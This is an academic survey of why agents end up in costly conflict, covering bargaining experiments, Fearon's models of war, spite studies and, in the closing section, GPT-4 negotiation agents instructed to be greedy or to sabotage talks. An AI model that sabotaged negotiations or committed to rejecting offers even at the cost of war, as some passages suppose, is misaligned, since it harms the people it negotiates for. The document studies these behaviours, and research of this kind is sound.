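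Stastny and colleagues treat a norm as a rule about what agents should do, how to recognise a violation and how to respond to one. A welfare function can specify what agents should do. They use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where independently trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions.

Agents learned to play four games using two methods. The first method takes into account how the other agent will learn. The second is a version of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that seems to defect. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In a repeated concert game and an unequal coin game, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents with the same welfare function played each other, and sharply when their welfare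 functions differed.

The cause is fairly clear in the concert game. The agents knew each other's payoffs, so private information can't explain the failures. Neither agent could gain from a mismatch, so neither had an incentive to defect.

In the unequal coin game, a disagreement over fairness can turn into deliberate harm. The agents earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. Under a norm that also gives weight to equality, the other agent may sometimes take a coin alone. Tit-for-tat agents classified some moves that followed an impartial norm as defection and punished them. A log of such a game would show one agent hurting another on purpose, although the dispute began when an agent mistook a fair move for defection.

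To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues designed norm-adaptive agents, which accept several welfare functions. Before punishing, such an agent checks whether its partner is merely following a different norm. If so, it picks again at random from the norms it accepts. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when they shared no acceptable norm.

But flexibility makes an agent easy to exploit. In the concert example, two flexible agents might settle on each concert half the time, giving the second agent 1.5 on average. If the first agent accepts only Bach, the flexible second agent gets 1 and the first gets 4. If both are rigid and insist on different concerts, they get nothing. Deciding how flexible to be is therefore a game of Chicken, in which each agent does best when it is rigid and its partner is flexible.

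Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose the first agent follows a Bach norm, the second follows a Stravinsky norm, and each norm is an equilibrium when both follow it. When the two meet, the first agent can't average more than 2. If it could, it would gain by breaking the Stravinsky norm against a partner who followed it, so that norm wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent can't average more than 1. The paper states this limit for every pairing, but the argument works only when each agent follows the norm that favours it.

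Agreeing on a norm in advance may not settle the dispute. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that any method of choosing a norm will favour one side, so the agents have to bargain over the method too. He thinks developers might find agreement easier than their future AI systems would, because the developers know less about which norm would benefit them.

### How people come to favour their own side

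People may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it implies, because each interprets the evidence in their own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments showing that this self-serving bias can cause an impasse.

The experiments used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and another the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of case material. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, they had to accept the decision of a judge, who had awarded $30,560, a figure the participants didn't know. The experimenters converted the results into small payments or points towards a course grade.

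A deal that suited both sides always existed. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of MIT lecture notes, each side paid $25,000 in fees if the pair never settled. The plaintiff would therefore have kept $5,560, and the defendant would have paid $55,560 in total. Both would have done better with an immediate settlement anywhere between those amounts.

Before negotiating, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded. A close guess earned a bonus, so participants had little reason to exaggerate. In the earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

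A link between biased guesses and impasse doesn't prove that the bias causes the impasse, because a combative person might both overrate their own case and refuse to compromise. In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this problem by varying when people learned their roles. Some knew from the start whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. Others read the case and guessed the award before learning their role, just before negotiating. The stakes and the evidence were the same, but people who knew their role from the start reached an impasse more often.

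Autor notes that the timing of the roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in participants' perceptions. This suggests that knowing their roles caused impasse by changing how participants read the evidence. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in a computer laboratory, with results largely in line with the original.

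In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tried to remove the bias by asking half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The instructions also warned that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, which may have contributed to the effect. But in earlier work, just telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

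The participants' guesses also help explain why a settlement can become harder to reach as a negotiation goes on. At the start, a pair could together save up to $50,000 in fees by settling, so even if the plaintiff expected $40,000 more from the judge than the defendant did, some settlement would still have looked better to both. By the last few minutes, they could save at most $10,000, and a $40,000 gap would have ruled out any settlement that both preferred. The average gap was $41,800 among pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 among those that settled. Many of the failed pairs probably passed up a deal early on because they hoped for a better one, and later sincerely preferred to go to the judge.

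*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports an earlier experiment with simulated strikes, in which the size of the two sides' biases strongly predicted how long a strike lasted. A field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards also linked self-serving judgments to impasse. The field evidence is weaker because, as Autor points out, the negotiators may have answered strategically or some other factor may explain the link.

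A biased negotiator can also misjudge what the other side will accept. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* models take-it-or-leave-it offers that fail because proposers don't realise that their own view of fairness is biased. They expect the other side to consider the offer fair and are surprised when it is rejected. This is miscoordination, even if both sides come away convinced that the other acted in bad faith.

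### A bargainer who accepts the risk

A bargainer who understands the risk is harder to classify. Suppose a negotiator could have 50 but holds out for 60, knowing there is a 10% chance the other side will walk out. The other side walks out, and both get nothing.

This can reasonably be called miscoordination. The negotiator wanted a deal throughout and would have taken the 50 if she had known what the other side would do. She gambled, and breakdown was the outcome she hoped to avoid. The driver who dared because he thought the other would probably swerve was in the same position.

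The case for calling it conflict is that she put both sides' gains at risk to get a larger share. If her estimate is accurate, holding out raises her average payoff from 50 to 54 but lowers the other side's from 50 to 36, since it gets 40 when it gives in and nothing when it doesn't. The other side bears most of the harm from a risk it may never have agreed to take. She also has no mistake to correct, so she would do the same again.

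"Miscoordination" describes her choice better, because she never preferred the breakdown to a deal she thought she could get. How to prevent the next impasse still depends on whether she judged the risk correctly. If she thought the risk was 10% when it was 40%, better information would have changed her mind, because holding out at the actual risk was worth only 36. If she was right about the risk, only different incentives would help, such as a penalty for failing to agree.

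Other bargainers refuse a final offer even though they know exactly what will follow. Torges suggests that an AI system might reject an unfair offer even when the result is war, because it has committed to rejecting such offers so that others can't exploit it. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein says that people, too, will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair. These refusals are deliberate, even if the bargainer had hoped never to have to make them.

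An investigator first needs to know whether any deal would have suited both sides. With language-model agents, an experimenter can easily control this by writing each side's limit into its instructions. If the seller may not go below 60 and the buyer may not go above 80, any price from 60 to 80 is acceptable to both, and an impasse is a breakdown. If the seller may not go below 80 and the buyer may not go above 60, no price is acceptable to both, and ending without a deal is the correct result. An impasse rate that mixes the two cases is a poor measure of how well the agents bargain. With the limits fixed, the experimenter can vary whether the agents know each other's limits, how firm their instructions tell them to be, or which idea of fairness they follow.

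Offering better terms can then distinguish hard bargaining from a refusal to settle at all. A negotiator who was holding out for 60 should accept a final offer of 60, and an agent that rejects unfair offers should accept a division that meets its own standard of fairness. An agent that turns down even the terms it asked for was probably not trying to reach a deal. The offer has to be final, because a hard bargainer may otherwise take the concession as a sign of weakness and ask for more.

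Concessions during the negotiation are less reliable evidence. A bargainer who concedes more as the deadline approaches clearly wants some deal, but one who never concedes may have made a commitment it can't withdraw. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom be sure whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident.

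## Costly conflict between agents that do not want to harm each other

The bargainers who each demanded 60 of 100 went home with nothing. In other disputes, the parties can fight over the prize when talks fail, through a war, a strike or a court case. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree in advance on a likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states that know this would ever go to war.

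A state that expects to gain more from war than it loses should still prefer a deal that gives it the same gain without the losses, so the expected gain isn't enough to explain why it fights. Fearon also sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thinks both are common, but he wanted to know whether war could happen without them.

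### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and fighting costs A c_A and costs B c_B. Fighting is then worth *p* − c_A to A on average, and 1 − *p* − c_B to B. A prefers any share above *p* − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any division that gives A less than *p* + c_B. Fearon calls the shares between these two limits the bargaining range.

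If A's chance of winning is 0.5 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to each of them. Any deal that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

The range is c_A + c_B wide, so it exists whenever fighting is costly. This is true even when one side is much stronger, so a difference in strength affects how the prize is divided but doesn't explain why the sides fight. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, B's expected payoff from war would be −0.1, and B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight.

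Fearon measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares more about winning has lower costs, even if it expects the same casualties. He also assumes that neither side enjoys taking risks. A leader who would rather gamble on an even chance of getting everything or nothing than accept a certain half might reject every deal in the range. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible example.

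### When one side's costs are private

War can still happen if one side doesn't know how much the other will concede. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.5 and its cost is still 0.2, but B's cost is 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 otherwise. A knows these odds, but only B knows its actual cost. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

B will accept any demand up to 0.5 plus its own cost, which means up to 0.9 if its cost is high and up to 0.6 if its cost is low. A therefore has two demands worth considering:

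- 0.6, which B always accepts
- 0.9, which B accepts with probability 0.6 and otherwise rejects, leaving A with a war worth 0.3

The risky demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 on average, so A makes it, and war follows with probability 0.4.

If war breaks out, B has chosen it deliberately, because a B with low costs gets 0.4 from fighting and would have got only 0.1 from accepting A's offer. A made no mistake either, since it judged the odds correctly. Yet both would have preferred a deal that gave A 0.45 and B 0.55 to war.

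War is most likely when A is just confident enough to make the risky demand. That demand is better for A only if B's cost is more than 50% likely to be high. If that probability were 0.4, A would play safe and there would be no war. At 0.6 there is war 40% of the time, and at 0.9 only 10% of the time.

A can't solve the problem by asking B about its costs. If B's costs are high, it gets only 0.1 when A demands 0.9, but it would get 0.4 if it persuaded A that its costs were low. B would therefore claim to have low costs whether or not it had them, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements don't themselves change the payoffs, and A doesn't choose randomly among demands, A will demand the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

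If A could verify B's cost of war, it would demand 0.9 from a high-cost B and 0.6 from a low-cost B, and B would accept, which would prevent the war. A would then average 0.78 instead of 0.66. But A would keep the whole gain from avoiding war, so a low-cost B has no reason to prove its cost unless A offers it something in return.

States that have no way to prove their resolve can try to show it by building weapons, mobilising troops or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such an action is convincing only if a less determined state would be afraid to take it. Actions that raise the risk of war meet this condition well, so a state may make war more likely by trying to show that it is willing to fight.

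Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how strongly he supported Austria's plans, because openness would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Concealing his support kept him from asking Britain directly what it would do.

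States may also know things about their own strength that they can't safely reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. Fearon reports that most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to.

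### When a promise will not hold

Two sides that know everything relevant about each other may still fight if nobody can enforce a deal between them, as in the earlier example of a state that attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger.

In Fearon's model of this situation, A and B divide a new prize worth 1 in every round. Each round is followed by another with probability δ. In each round A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights. They fight at most once, and the winner takes that round's prize and all the later ones. A's chance of winning a fight is *p*₁ in the first round and a higher *p*₂ in every later round.

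Let *p*₁ be 0.3, *p*₂ be 0.7, δ be 0.7 and each side's cost of fighting be 0.2. The average number of rounds, including the first, is then 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.33.

- If B fights in the first round, it wins with probability 0.7 and expects 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13.
- If B waits, A will demand 0.76 in each later round, which leaves B with 0.24, just enough to keep it from fighting. Even if A gives B the whole first prize, B expects only 1 + 0.24 × 2.33 = 1.56.

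B therefore fights immediately, whatever A offers in the first round. A deal that gave B 70% of every prize would be worth 2.33 to B and 1 to A, which is 0.2 more than each expects from war. But B knows that A would abandon the deal in the second round.

In general, B fights in the first round if

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B > 1 + δ(1 − *x*)/(1 − δ),

where *x* = *p*₂ + c_B(1 − δ) is the share that A will demand later. This simplifies to

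δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B fights. If δ were 0.3 instead, the left side would be −0.09 and the right side 0.098, and A could prevent a war by offering B enough in the first round. A longer future therefore makes war more likely here, whereas it usually makes cooperation easier in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Fearon points out that B attacks because it dislikes the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it expects A to attack later. Assuring B that A has no plans to attack therefore wouldn't help, but it would help if A could give up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon thinks this explains an old practice in European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well.

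*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives a more general condition. Two sides can't avoid a conflict if the amount one of them could secure by fighting is about to rise by more than they would together save by keeping the peace. In Powell's version of the model, war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. When the future matters almost as much as the present, a declining state fights if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, for example, the declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

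An advantage to whoever strikes first can have the same effect. Suppose the attacker wins with probability 0.75 and each side loses 0.2 of the prize's value by fighting. Each can then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so both would need more than half of the prize to stay peaceful. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's reasoning that this amounts to a large and rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Each side would gain by attacking even an opponent that was certain to stay peaceful, whereas the players who attacked out of fear in the preemptive-strike experiments could have waited safely if they had trusted each other.

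A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finnish leaders believed he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

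The bargaining range helps only if some possible division falls inside it. If only one prince can sit on a throne, A's share must be 0 or 1, and in the example with costs of 0.2, both fall outside the range of 0.3 to 0.7.

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle but doubts that it often does. The side that gets the prize can compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When states don't use such methods, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle. For example, two rival kings could have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but nobody in Spain would have accepted it.

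Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize is never a separate cause of war. War is already a lottery for the prize, but fighting also harms both sides. If A and B tossed a coin instead, each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, but would expect 0.5 rather than 0.3. But the loser of the toss would get nothing, so it would prefer to start a war, which would still be worth 0.3 to it. A and B need someone to enforce the result, so their underlying problem is commitment. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which binding arbitration saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

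The argument seems right for parties who care only about who ends up with the prize. It is less convincing for sacred places, which other scholars have proposed as an example of an indivisible prize. A believer who thinks it shameful to stake a shrine on a coin toss may refuse the toss even if the result is enforceable and the odds are the same as in a war.

### Testing the theory in the laboratory

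An experimenter can control how much players value the future, which historians can't easily measure in leaders. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), had students play Fearon's game of shifting power with the numbers used above. The chance of another round was 70% for 36 students, which should lead to war, and 30% for another 36, which shouldn't. In each pair, one student offered a share of the prize, and the other either accepted it or chose a costly lottery for the whole prize. Each student played anonymously against every other student in the session, then played them all again.

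A first-round offer of 0.73 should be just enough to prevent a conflict when there is a 30% chance of another round, but no offer is enough when the chance is 70%. The table shows how often students rejected first-round offers in the second series of matches, when they had more experience.

| First-round offers | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% rejected | 51% rejected |
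| Offers of at least 0.7 | 61% rejected | 35% rejected |

The difference across all offers is weak evidence, because a gap that size could easily be chance and did not appear in the first series. Many of these rejections were responses to low offers. Students in the group with the shorter future offered only 0.63 on average, so their partners were often right to refuse. Comparing only generous offers is fairer, and that gap is large and much harder to attribute to chance.

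The shift in power probably caused many of the conflicts. But students with little future to worry about still rejected about a third of the generous offers. Some of those offers were slightly below 0.73, and the other rejections may reflect confusion, a liking for the gamble or annoyance at the partner. The theory can explain rejections without spite, as Tingley emphasises, but the rejection rates don't show that spite was absent. In the other group, students accepted 39% of generous offers even though rejecting them paid more on average, so they chose conflict less often than the theory predicts.

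The students in Tingley's experiment had no private information, so it tests only the commitment problem. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a different laboratory experiment on whether commitment problems keep people from agreeing on efficient policies. Its results also broadly supported the theory.

### Can the theory explain a particular war?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts most of Fearon's reasoning but argues that it makes individual wars impossible to predict. Anything that both sides can observe, such as the size of their armies, will already be reflected in the deal they reach, so war must come from something that at least one of them couldn't observe. In the example with private costs, A goes to war only when B's cost turns out to be low. If A had known this, it would have demanded less and avoided war. A historian who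 knows only what A knew can't predict the war any better than A could, so whether a particular crisis leads to war will look random to the historian too.

Fearon concedes part of this point. Private information and the lack of a world government are always present, so they can't explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. But his models predict how the rate of war changes with the costs of fighting or the speed of a shift in power, and Tingley's experiment tests one such prediction.

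Gartzke acknowledges that his argument also depends on the investigator knowing no more than the parties did. That is often true of a historian writing about secretive governments, but an experimenter who assigned B's cost knows why B fought.

Gartzke is even more doubtful about commitment problems. He asks why two sides that eventually settle couldn't have agreed on the same terms before fighting. If a declining state attacks and cripples its rival, the attacker becomes the one that can't promise not to exploit its strength, so the problem seems to remain with the roles reversed. If the only solution is to fight until one side collapses, most states should find the prospect so terrible that they make concessions instead. Gartzke concludes that wars of this kind must be intense and rare. Leventoğlu and Slantchev also think earlier accounts of commitment problems didn't explain well enough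 how such wars end.

The objection about changing sides doesn't seem decisive. In Fearon's model, the danger comes from a shift in strength that hasn't happened yet. Once A has finished growing stronger, the two sides settle peacefully in every round, on terms that favour A. A war that leaves one side permanently weaker can therefore end in a stable peace, though on terms that are bad for the loser.

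Gartzke also suggests that the rising side could pay its rival in advance. In the worked example, B needs at least 2.13 to stay peaceful, but A can credibly offer only 1.56, so A would have to find another 0.57 elsewhere. A would benefit from borrowing the money, since it would still end up with 1.2 instead of the 0.8 it expects from war. So the theory applies only when the rising side can't raise enough money, or when money can't replace the prize.

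Other critics object that real wars involve misperception and hatred. The political scientist David Lake argued that the theory explains the Iraq War poorly, partly because both the American and Iraqi governments made clearly biased decisions. Saddam Hussein was also trying to impress Iran and Iraq's Kurds, while the theory usually considers only two parties. Jonathan Kirshner questioned whether rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds, since sports pundits watch the same games but make different predictions.

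Fearon replies that nobody can tell how much irrationality matters without first working out what rational parties would do. His evidence partly supports the critics, though. If leaders often disagreed about relative strength because of private information, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way. He suggests that the difficulty of judging complicated military questions may cause more of these disagreements than private information does.

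Hatred would enter the model as a lower cost of fighting. If A enjoys the fight so much that its cost becomes −0.3, and B's cost is still 0.2, then A will accept nothing below 0.8 and B will concede nothing above 0.7. No deal suits both, which is enough to explain the war. If A's cost is −0.1, however, both would accept 0.65. A side that mildly enjoys fighting may therefore still prefer a deal, and if it goes to war, the reason may be private information or an inability to commit.

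### Restoring peace with proof or enforcement

A side that starts a war deliberately may not wish its opponent any harm. An investigator can find out what prevented a settlement by removing one obstacle at a time.

| Change | Private information | Inability to commit | Strong enjoyment of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can verify each other's costs and strength | Peace | War continues | War continues |
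| A third party enforces agreements about later rounds | War continues | Peace | War continues |

This would be easy to try with AI agents, because the experimenter can write each agent's costs and chances of winning into its instructions. Clifton and colleagues apply the same two causes to advanced AI, but there seem to be no published experiments that separately give AI agents verified information and enforceable agreements to see which one stops a costly conflict. The two worked examples would be a reasonable starting point. In the private-cost example, telling A that B's cost is 0.1 should lower A's demand from 0.9 to 0.6. In the shifting-power example, the agents already know everything, so only an enforceable division of the later prizes should stop B from fighting.

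The experimenter would first have to check that the agents can do the arithmetic. An agent that fights in the second example may have calculated that waiting is worth at most 1.56, or it may just be reacting to being told that its rival is getting stronger. If δ falls to 0.3, an agent that did the calculation should accept a safe deal, while one that was just reacting may fight anyway.

Past conflicts don't allow such experiments, but their timing can hint at the cause. If the cause is private information, war should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other. Powell points out that the opposite happened before the Second World War. Britain made concessions for much of the 1930s, while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and decided to fight as it grew more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information,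 since after a few years both sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

Verified information can start a war. B will accept a fair division today if it doesn't know that A is about to grow stronger. An investigator who shows B the evidence in the hope of calming the dispute gives B a reason to attack before that happens.

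## Choosing to harm: spite, punishment and aggression for gain

The states in Fearon's models fight deliberately, but each would rather have the same gains without a war. Other agents choose to harm someone even when nothing prevents a settlement. They may do so for several reasons:

- **Spite.** An agent pays 1 point to make another lose 5, because it values the loss itself.
- **Gain.** A trading agent pays 1 point to knock a rival's server offline, because it will then win a contract worth 3. Extortion also belongs here, since hurting a victim who refuses to pay persuades the next one to pay. So does an attack made out of fear, where the gain is safety.
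- **Punishment.** An agent pays 1 point to take 3 from a partner that cheated it.
- **Side effect.** A delivery robot takes the last charging point, knowing that another robot's battery will run out.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention in a way that distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for it had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. The delivery robot would still take the charging point if the other robot's battery were bound to fail anyway, so it didn't intend the failure. The trading agent wouldn't pay to attack a server that was about to crash anyway, so it intended the outage. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop a similar definition and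 use it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour.

The spiteful agent and the punisher also intend the harm, because neither would give up anything to cause a loss that was going to happen anyway. Two further changes distinguish them from each other and from the trading agent. The table shows whether each agent would still act under each change.

| Reason for the harm | The other agent will lose the points anyway | The agent gets its gain without acting | The other agent did nothing wrong |
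|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gain | No | No | Yes |
| Punishment | No | Yes | No |
| Side effect | Yes | No | Yes |

Real agents can have two motives at once. Suppose the trading agent also enjoys its rival's losses. It would still attack to win the contract if the rival were certain to lose the money anyway, or to hurt the rival if the contract were already safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases by holding several outcomes fixed together. If both outcomes were guaranteed, the agent would have no reason to attack, so it intended both.

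The definition oddly counts the owner's loss in a theft as a side effect, because a thief would still take a wallet that its owner was about to drop into the sea and would have lost anyway. That is reasonable for judging whether the thief is hostile, but it doesn't make the theft an accident.

### How much spite causes a crash

A simple model of spite gives an agent the utility

*x* − *sy*,

where *x* is its own payoff, *y* is the other agent's payoff and *s* measures how spiteful it is. An agent with *s* = 0 is indifferent to the other, and one with *s* = 1 cares only about the gap between their scores.

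In the Chicken game from the first section, a driver gets 3 if both swerve, 4 for daring while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other dares, and 0 in a crash. If the other driver swerves, daring is better for any *s*, because the driver gets more and the other gets less. If the other driver dares, swerving is worth 1 − 4*s* and crashing is worth 0. So once *s* is above 1/4, daring is the best choice whatever the other driver does.

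A less spiteful driver still cares what the other will do. If *p* is the probability that the other swerves, daring is better when

*p* > (1 − 4*s*)/(2 − 2*s*).

The threshold is 1/2 with *s* = 0, as before, but falls to 1/3 with *s* = 0.1. Suppose two drivers with *s* = 0.1 each think the other will swerve with probability 0.4. Both dare and crash, although indifferent drivers with the same beliefs would both have swerved. But either spiteful driver would have swerved had it known that the other would dare, since swerving was then worth 0.6 to it and crashing was worth 0. The crash is therefore still miscoordination, even though it wouldn't have happened without the spite. An investigator who found the spite and looked no further would miss a simple remedy, which is to tell one driver what the other is about to do.

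Mild spite makes other breakdowns more likely too. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who would need to be 75% sure of its partner without spite needs to be 83% sure if *s* is 0.1. In the dispute over a prize worth 1, with even odds and a cost of 0.2 to each side, indifferent parties would both accept any share for A between 0.3 and 0.7. If both have *s* = 0.25, this range shrinks to between 0.38 and 0.62. They can still make a deal, but a demand based on a wrong guess is more likely to fall outside the range.

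### Paying to destroy other people's money

To measure spite, an experimenter has to remove the other reasons for doing harm. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, removed gain as a motive. Groups of four people earned money by betting, and two people in each group received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone then had one chance to anonymously "burn" the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence per pound destroyed.

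Nobody could profit from burning other players' money, but 62.5% of the players did it, and players lost 48.7% of their earnings on average. Confusion doesn't explain much of this, because 62% of those who seemed to understand the rules also burned money. Players burned noticeably less only when the price of burning reached 25 pence.

The price gives a rough measure of *s*, since someone motivated only by spite should burn whenever *s* is greater than the price per pound. A person who burns at 25 pence would therefore also dare in Chicken whatever the other driver did, if they felt the same way about that driver. But they may well feel differently. Most players burned the richest person's money at least as much as anyone else's, and those who had received no gift cared whether the others had earned their money. Zizzo and Oswald think the players with gifts expected others to burn their money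 and were retaliating in advance. These players may have had nothing against someone who was no richer than they were and posed no threat.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo made retaliating in advance less attractive by applying the decisions of only one player, drawn at random after everyone had chosen. A player whose decisions counted therefore lost no money to burning by others. Almost half of the players still paid to burn money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings. But most of them targeted richer players more heavily, so envy and a wish for equality remain possible motives.

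In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove inequality as well. Forty students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, with the same expected pay for everyone. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost, and pairs stayed together throughout. In the open version, the partner could see how much the student had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed some of the money, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible.

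Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Partners were anonymous in both, so the difference came from being able to hide the act. In the open version, victims retaliated immediately, which gave students good reason to hold back. Destruction jumped in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty. Their data count against two other explanations, since students didn't destroy more after a round in which they had lost more, and students with low earnings didn't destroy more than others. But they concede that students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. Destruction was also free, so even a very small *s*, or boredom, could have led students to destroy money. An experiment that charged students for destroying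 money would better test whether they would accept a loss to cause harm.

Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The moral costs of nastiness*, did charge a price, and had people play only once so that they had no later retaliation to fear. Destruction became significantly more common when there was a chance that the victim would lose the money anyway. The simple model of spite predicts the opposite. If the victim will lose an amount *L* anyway with probability *q*, paying *c* to destroy it is worth

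*sL*(1 − *q*) − *c*,

which falls as *q* rises. People were more willing to pay when their action was less likely to make a difference, presumably because they felt less guilty about it. This complicates the use of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition as a test on people, because making the harm more likely to happen anyway weakens the reason to cause it but also weakens the reason not to.

*Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies with 22,200 participants. People reduced others' earnings about 30% of the time, and destroyed about 20% of what they could have. They caused harm more often in one-shot games, and destroyed more when the victim belonged to another group. The 30% doesn't measure how often people are spiteful, because the studies include feuds, in which players retaliate against each other, and the preemptive-strike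 games, in which most attacks came from fear.

### Anger at a choice or dislike of the result

Punishment and spite can look the same in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A spiteful responder who would give up as much as *s* dollars to make the proposer lose one dollar should reject any share below *s*/(1 + *s*), which is 25% when *s* is 1/3. People typically reject offers below about a quarter, but they may be punishing the proposer for being unfair.

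Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared offers from a person with offers from a random device. People were more willing to accept a small share from the device. A responder who was spiteful or disliked unequal results should have treated the two offers alike if the other player received the rest in both cases. The extra rejections of a person's offers are therefore good evidence of punishment. Rejections of small offers from a device need another explanation, such as spite, dislike of inequality or a misunderstanding of the rules.

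People may also punish someone who has done nothing to them personally. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could pay 1 token to destroy 5 belonging to someone who had earned a bonus by looking up a language model's answer. As in the earlier money-burning games, nobody gained from this, but the researchers designed the experiment so that the main motive would be to remove money the victim didn't deserve. To separate this motive from spite, an experimenter can offer people the same choice when the other person earned the bonus unaided.

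### Language models instructed to be hostile

Experimenters can instruct a language model to be hostile, so they know the cause if an interaction then fails. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six GPT-4 agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. Each agent had its own secret scores for the 720 possible deals, and at least five agents, including the project's leader and its funder, had to find a deal acceptable. The researchers instructed most agents to compromise, but in some games they instructed one or two to be greedy, or one to sabotage the talks.

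| Agents in the negotiation | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| One greedy agent, not the leader | 57% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |
| Saboteur with no assigned target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

An observer couldn't have told from the failure rate whether an ordinary member of the group was greedy or trying to wreck the talks. With only 20 games in each condition, even the drop from 81% to about 60% could be due to chance. The rule was also slightly stricter in the saboteur's games, where all five other agents had to accept the deal.

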